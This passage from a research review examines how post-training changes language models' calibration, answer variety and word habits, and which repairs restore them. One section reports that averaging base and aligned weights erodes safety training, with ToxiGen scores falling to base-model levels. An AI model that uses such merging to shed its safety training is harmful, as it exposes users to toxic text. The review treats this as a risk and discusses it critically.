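Parikh also tested a few open models at successive training stages, which gives the base-model comparison that the closed assistants lack. Post-training reduced the entropy of 20 answers to each prompt by 1.61 bits in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 and by 2.10 bits in the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3.1. SFT accounted for most of the loss in both. Tülu 3, with 8 billion parameters, lost only 0.92 bits, so the gap between it and the similarly sized OLMo 3 is larger than the gap between the two OLMo models. Parikh sampled the base models as plain text completion, so part of the measured loss comes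 from the models learning to answer the question at all.

The base models already leaned towards popular answers. They gave the highest probability to the most common of about six candidates in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. SFT did not increase that share, but in the 32-billion-parameter model it moved more probability onto the top-ranked candidate, a kind of sharpening that accuracy tests miss.

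### Confidence that developers do not report

In 2023, OpenAI published GPT-4's calibration before and after post-training, but other developers did not take up the practice. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, reviewed the public reports on nine model families or releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2. All nine include results from dozens of ability and safety tests, but none includes calibration. The researchers call their review illustrative and say they may have missed isolated cases.

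Readers therefore cannot tell from these reports whether a developer's largest assistant is better calibrated than its smallest. Developers could measure calibration with most existing benchmarks in mathematics, programming and factual knowledge, which already mark each answer right or wrong. They would also need the assistant's confidence in each answer, which they can get by asking for it, although the stated numbers depend on how the question is worded. Calibration is harder to measure in open-ended writing, because researchers have not agreed on what makes such an answer correct.

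The choice of measure would matter too. Suppose assistants A and B both answer 80 of 100 questions correctly. A states 80% confidence every time. B states 95% confidence on 80 answers, of which 76 are right, and 20% on the other 20, of which four are right. Both have an ECE of zero. But a user who checks B's 20 low-confidence answers will find 16 of its 20 errors, while a user of A can't tell from its stated confidence which answers to check.

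The Brier score does distinguish them. It is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. A scores 0.16 and B scores 0.07. A developer who published only the ECE of a small and a large assistant could therefore miss an improvement in how well users can tell which answers to doubt, which is what they need most.

Errors matter most when users cannot easily check an answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite evaluations in which leading models invented court decisions with complete confidence, and others that found wrong drug doses in medical answers. These evaluations show that models can make serious errors without warning users, but not how often current assistants do so or whether larger ones make fewer. Overconfidence is also a risk in automated systems where one model's output feeds into another. The first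 model's confidence may determine whether the system acts, asks a person or stops, so an overconfident mistake can pass through every later step.

Checking an assistant's answer by repeating the question may also work poorly on current models, since most of those in the census give only one or two different answers in eight attempts, even when hundreds would be acceptable. A direct test would compare how often they repeat right and wrong answers to factual questions.

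### Stock phrases and strange creatures

Repeated words are the easiest habits to measure in prose and poetry. In *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) had 16 open aligned models write more than 1.1 million poems in 15 forms and on 248 subjects. The models have 3 to 32 billion parameters, so they are much smaller than the main commercial assistants. The researchers had language models write roughly 70,000 different prompts so that the wording of any one request would not influence the results.

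Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems. Other habits were specific to one model family. The smallest Gemma 3 model used "plea" in 53% of its poems and the largest in 26%, while no other model exceeded 2%. The Ministral models began 16.8% of their poems with "in twilight's hush".

The models can use many more words than they normally do. Each rhymed between 3,794 and 6,929 different words across its poems, but the most common 1% of rhyming pairs made up between 31% and 50% of all occurrences. In a collection of published human poems, the figure was 12%.

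That comparison exaggerates the difference. The human collection has only 1,442 poems, compared with about 70,000 from each model. Many rhymes appear just once in a small collection, so the most common 1% of rhymes account for a smaller share of it. Matthews and Hamilton also note that the human collection is not balanced across forms and subjects, and that its poets are unusually skilled.

Larger models used more distinct rhyming words, with a correlation of 0.77 with parameter count. Readers may hardly notice this improvement, because a rhyme that appears once in 70,000 poems counts as much towards the total as one that appears in every tenth poem. The share of a model's vocabulary that it used in rhymes had no statistically significant correlation with size.

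The researchers also measured how many words two poems by the same model share when their form and subject match. Overlap was highest in the two smallest Qwen3 models, but it was almost the same in the OLMo models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, at 0.097 and 0.096. Increasing a model's size seems to expand the range of words it can use more reliably than it changes the words it uses by default.

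Assistants can also be more original than people in a single answer. *AlienBench* (2026) asked ten models to describe alien creatures, and three judges scored how far each creature's structure departs from life on Earth. With the basic prompt, every model scored higher than the human average of 1.93. The models' average scores across all prompts ranged from 3.28 to 6.55, and the open models scored higher than the closed ones. The scores do not measure how varied, coherent or well written the descriptions are.

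## Whether the losses can be reversed, and whether size helps

If a small change brings an ability back, post-training hid the ability but did not erase it. The smallest changes leave the aligned model as it is and alter only how someone phrases a request or interprets the model's probabilities. Other repairs change the model's weights. Their success is weaker evidence that the ability was still there, because new training or weights taken from the base model may have restored an ability that post-training had erased.

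### Rescaling the probabilities

Temperature scaling raises each of a model's probabilities to the power 1/T and rescales them to total 1. Suppose an aligned model gives four options probabilities of 0.90, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01. At T = 2.5, these become 0.57, 0.19, 0.15 and 0.09. The first option is still the most likely, so accuracy stays the same, but the model's confidence falls by 33 percentage points. A tester chooses the T at which confidence best matches accuracy on questions with known answers.

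If post-training raised every probability to the same power, a single temperature would reverse the change exactly. Kadavath and colleagues came close to this in 2022, when they used a temperature of 2.5 to largely repair the calibration of Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter model after RLHF. Most of the base model's information about its own uncertainty must therefore have survived in that model.

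A single temperature can fail to calibrate a model that is more overconfident in some subjects than in others. For example, on a test with two options per question, a model might always be 95% confident but be right 80% of the time in history and 60% in law. Matching its confidence to its accuracy would take a temperature of 2.1 for history and 7.3 for law. A compromise of 3 would give a confidence of 73%, which is 7 points too low for history and 13 too high for law.

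*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) fitted a temperature on a mixture of general, medical and science questions, then applied it to ARC-Challenge, a separate set of school science questions. For the aligned 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, ECE fell from 0.156 to 0.067 on the mixture but only from 0.133 to 0.116 on ARC-Challenge. For Vicuna-7B, an older assistant, the temperature cut ECE on ARC-Challenge from 0.085 to 0.022, a better result than on the mixture. All four models have 7 or 8 billion parameters, and their training and tests differ from Anthropic's, so these results don't show whether rescaling works better on larger models.

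### Asking for a confidence

Users who cannot see a model's probabilities can ask it how sure it is. In 2023, Tian and colleagues reported that when ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude stated their confidence, it was usually better calibrated than the probabilities they assigned to their answers, often with about half the error. But those probabilities came from models that had already been post-trained, which made them an easy baseline to beat.

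Later results were less encouraging. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues had models state their confidence as written percentages and found large calibration errors. In Llama and Qwen, the calibration loss from alignment grew with model size. Asking a model for its confidence is therefore an unreliable way to restore calibration, and the evidence gives no reason to expect it to become reliable in larger models.

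### Asking for something different

Variety responds much better to prompting. In the NoveltyBench study, Zhang and colleagues tested three alternatives to repeating the same prompt eight times, using Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro. Rewording the prompt each time barely helped, and neither did a system prompt that described the model as "a producer of unique answers". But when they kept the earlier answers in the conversation and asked for a different one each time, all three models roughly matched the variety of eight human writers. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro also exceeded the writers' utility score, which counts quality as well as variety.

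These large assistants can produce many of the answers they normally leave out, but they need to see their earlier answers to do so, as in the number and story tests.

*Verbalized Sampling* tries to get variety from a single request by asking the model for five answers, each with a probability. The paper argues that a collapsed model asked for one joke gives the most typical joke, while the most typical reply to a request for a distribution should resemble the distribution the model learned in pretraining. Its proof shows that such a reply could reproduce the base model's distribution if the written probabilities were accurate, but not that they will be. In one favourable test, the average probabilities that Claude 4 Sonnet wrote for the 50 US states came close to how often each state appears in a pretraining corpus.

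The most informative test used the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 and its base model. The researchers measured the variety of poems as 100% minus the average similarity in meaning between pairs. The base model scored 45.4%. With ordinary prompts, the aligned model scored 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO, which is 24% of the base model's score. With Verbalized Sampling, it scored about 30% after each stage and kept 67% of the base model's variety.

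DPO therefore seems to have hidden variety rather than removed it, since the new prompt gave about the same result before and after DPO. The drop from 45.4% to about 30% was already present after SFT, and prompting did not reverse it. Some of the variety lost in that drop may have been among bad poems. Still, the result agrees with *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, in which other prompts raised the variety of aligned models' stories without reaching the base models' level.

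### Do larger models gain more from the prompt?

Zhang and colleagues also report that larger models gain 1.5 to 2 times as much variety from their method. This claim is based on two pairs of closed models. For each pair, the table shows the gain in percentage points from the standard version of the prompt, first for the smaller model and then for the larger one. The gains are calculated from the published scores.

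| Task | GPT-4.1 mini → GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash → Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Poems | 6.4 → 4.6 | 6.2 → 14.8 |
| Stories | 10.4 → 10.2 | 12.4 → 11.2 |
| Jokes | 36.6 → 33.2 | 37.6 → 36.8 |

Averaged over the two pairs, the larger models gained about 1.5 times as much as the smaller ones on poems, entirely because of Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the other five comparisons, the smaller model gained slightly more. The researchers also tested two more elaborate versions of the prompt. Across all three versions, the larger model gained more in 6 of 18 comparisons.

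The larger model of each pair gave more varied output on all three tasks, with and without the standard version. This contradicts the usual pattern in open model families, where larger aligned models repeat themselves more. But without the base models, there is no way to tell whether GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost less variety in post-training or had more to begin with.

Much of the benefit comes from asking for several answers at once. The score for GPT-4.1's jokes rose from 27.0% to 58.0% when the researchers asked for five at a time, and only to 60.2% when they also asked for probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* reports a similar result for questions with many valid answers. Its baseline prompt asked for all the answers at once. After 100 answers, adding probabilities to that request changed the share of valid answers covered from 92.4% to 93.8% for an 8-billion-parameter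 Llama, and from 92.8% to 87.2% for GPT-4o.

A list can also lower quality. GPT-4.1's poems fell from 68.6 to 63.7 on a judge model's scale with the standard prompt, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at about 65.

Some tasks need a random choice as well as a varied list. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tests several corrective prompts for such tasks. One includes how often the model gave each answer in 200 earlier runs (in the example, it chose the digit 3 in 94.5% of them) and asks it to match a target distribution. Another includes 20 examples in the right proportions. A third instructs the model to draw a random number between 0 and 1 and use it to select an option, but a model that cannot choose a digit at random will probably not draw that number at random either.

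A simple solution is to have the model write a probability for each answer, then have a program draw one at random according to those probabilities.

### Averaging the weights

Anyone who has both the base and the aligned model can combine them. Hu and colleagues did this for Gemma-3, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 by averaging each pair of corresponding weights:

merged weight = (1 − λ) · base weight + λ · aligned weight

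The coefficient λ is 0 for the base model and 1 for the aligned model. Their main results use a variant that averages along an arc instead of a straight line, but the two give almost the same scores. Merging requires no training and no GPU.

The table, calculated from their results, covers merges at λ = 0.5. The accuracy columns give the gain on MMLU-Pro in percentage points, first over the aligned model and then over the more accurate of the two parents. The calibration column shows how much of the ECE increase caused by alignment was removed by the merge. The last column gives accuracy on IFEval, the instruction-following test.

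| Model | Gain over aligned | Gain over better parent | Calibration loss reversed | Instructions followed, aligned → merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 4B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 60% | 70% → 35% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 4.3 | 1.7 | 53% | 77% → 48% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 4.1 | 2.5 | 59% | 81% → 52% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.9 | 0.3 | 79% | 41% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 3.6 | 3.6 | 82% | 58% → 39% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.4 | 1.9 | 78% | 71% → 51% |

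In every case, the merged model was more accurate than both the base model and the aligned model it was made from. It beat the aligned model by over 4 points at 12 and 27 billion parameters, partly because alignment had reduced accuracy at those sizes. Its gains over the base model there were 1.7 and 2.5 points.

Hu and colleagues conclude that merging becomes much more effective in larger models. The accuracy results for Gemma support this, but in Qwen2.5 the 3-billion-parameter model gained more accuracy than the 7-billion one. The share of lost calibration that merging restored shows no trend with size in either family. Model family matters more than size for merging, as it does for calibration.

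The merged model, however, often ignores instructions. A merge that stays closer to the aligned model should lose less of the ability to follow them, and in the larger Gemma models it does. At λ = 0.9, the 27-billion-parameter model recovered 31% of its lost calibration and dropped 3 points on IFEval. The 12-billion model recovered 20% and dropped 1 point, while the 4-billion model recovered 19% and dropped almost 10. This is some evidence that size helps, but only in Gemma. At the same setting, the Qwen models dropped 10 to 15 points and the 8-billion-parameter Llama dropped 34.

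Safety training was even more fragile. On ToxiGen, a test of whether models avoid toxic text, the aligned 12-billion-parameter Gemma scored 86.4 and its base model scored 43.2. Gemma's score fell to 58.2 at λ = 0.9, and at λ = 0.5 it was no better than the base model's. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen fell from 82.8 to 58.1 at λ = 0.9, slightly below its base model's 60.3. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge changed little.

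Hu and colleagues argue that merging adds no new risk because anyone can already download the base model. This is largely true of the knowledge the models contain. But a merged model follows instructions better than its base, so it could be more useful to someone with harmful aims. A company that deployed one in place of its aligned model would also expose its users to more toxic text.

Merging also helped with variety, though the researchers tested this only at 12 billion parameters. On NoveltyBench, an intermediate merge combined high utility with more varied answers. On SimBench, which tests how well models predict the way groups of people divide their answers, the best merge scored 20.4, compared with 7.7 for the base model and 18.2 for the aligned one.

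These results show that one set of weights can combine good calibration with much of what alignment adds. They don't prove that the aligned weights still held the lost calibration, because half of each merged weight came from the base model.

### Training again

Xiao and colleagues trained four already aligned models on 3,000 multiple-choice questions, using the next-token loss on the correct letter. On new questions from the same sources, this calibration-aware fine-tuning cut ECE from 0.14–0.20 to 0.02–0.07. Accuracy rose by one to four points in all four models, and scores on general helpfulness tests stayed about the same.

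The researchers had also designed a second loss term that penalises calibration error directly. It works in repeated rounds:

1. Group the questions by the model's confidence in its favourite option.
2. Find how often the favourite is right in each group.
3. Train the model to give its favourite that probability.

The extra term made hardly any difference for this basic version of the method. This agrees with Nakkiran and colleagues' theory that the next-token loss by itself rewards calibrated confidence.

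The extra term mattered more when the researchers trained harder, on the text of the questions as well as the answers. For the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3, accuracy rose from 62% to 83% on questions from the training sources, but ECE was 0.09, compared with 0.02 for the basic method. Xiao and colleagues explain this with a threshold, the highest accuracy a model can reach while perfectly calibrated. They argue that a model below the threshold can be calibrated without losing accuracy, but that raising accuracy beyond it must worsen calibration. On ARC-Challenge, however, the harder training gave no higher accuracy than the basic method, so most of its extra accuracy applied only to familiar kinds of question.

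Fine-tuning also doesn't always beat a single temperature. On ARC-Challenge, it was much better for OLMo 2 and Mistral, about equal for Tulu 3 and slightly worse for Vicuna. The method has been shown to work only on multiple-choice questions and in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

A developer could also reward honest confidence during reinforcement learning. Suppose the model states a confidence q along with each answer. It earns 1 point if the answer is right and loses its Brier score, the squared difference between q and the result. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

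p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

This is highest at q = p, where it equals p². The model therefore does best by stating its true chance of being right. Because p² rises with p, it also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. The formula does not depend on the model's number of parameters.

Leng and colleagues applied a rougher version of this idea to models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, using their corrected reward model, and it mainly made Llama less confident in all its answers. A reward can train a model to report whatever information it has about its own accuracy, but a model with little such information will at best learn to state its average accuracy every time.

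Annotation-anchored training closed about 85% of the gap in variety for stories, in a model with 2.5 billion parameters. Two newer methods let the user or the training program steer the model towards different kinds of answer. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) proposes reinforcement learning in which special tokens set the mode the model answers in. *PRISM* (2026) gives the model a controllable way to reach several correct modes before reinforcement learning begins. It reports that this preserves variety during training on maths and code, where models that start from standard SFT collapse. Preserving variety could also matter for ability, because a model that keeps trying the same solution gets little new information from its rewards.

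### What users can get back

A user without access to the weights can recover variety more easily than calibration. Asking for a list, or for another answer in the same conversation, takes almost no effort and works on the largest assistants. An app developer can also request five answers behind the scenes and show each user one at random. Calibration is harder to recover because many services don't reveal probabilities. An organisation with a few hundred test questions could record how often the assistant is right when it claims to be 90% sure, and adjust later claims to match. This works only if the assistant doesn't claim 90% for nearly everything.

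A user who has the model's weights can fit a separate temperature for each subject, which keeps the safety training intact. Merging seems a poor choice for a public assistant, given the ToxiGen scores, but may suit research that needs realistic distributions of answers. If the base model is available, a user can avoid the need for repair by using it directly for estimates or first drafts.

In these experiments, the sharpening of answer probabilities seems mostly reversible, as does the loss of variety in Tulu 3 during DPO. The variety lost in SFT looks more like a real loss, because no prompt has brought it back. Style is harder to judge because the results differ between models. With Verbalized Sampling, the poems of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 became more than twice as varied in meaning, but their shared wording did not decrease. In the two Claude models, shared wording fell by about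 30%.

The more thorough repairs, which are the most likely to reverse a real loss, have the least evidence at large sizes. Tests of temperature scaling covered models with up to 52 billion parameters, and the prompting comparison with a base model went up to 70 billion. Tests of merging stopped at 27 billion, and tests of the calibration training at 8 billion.
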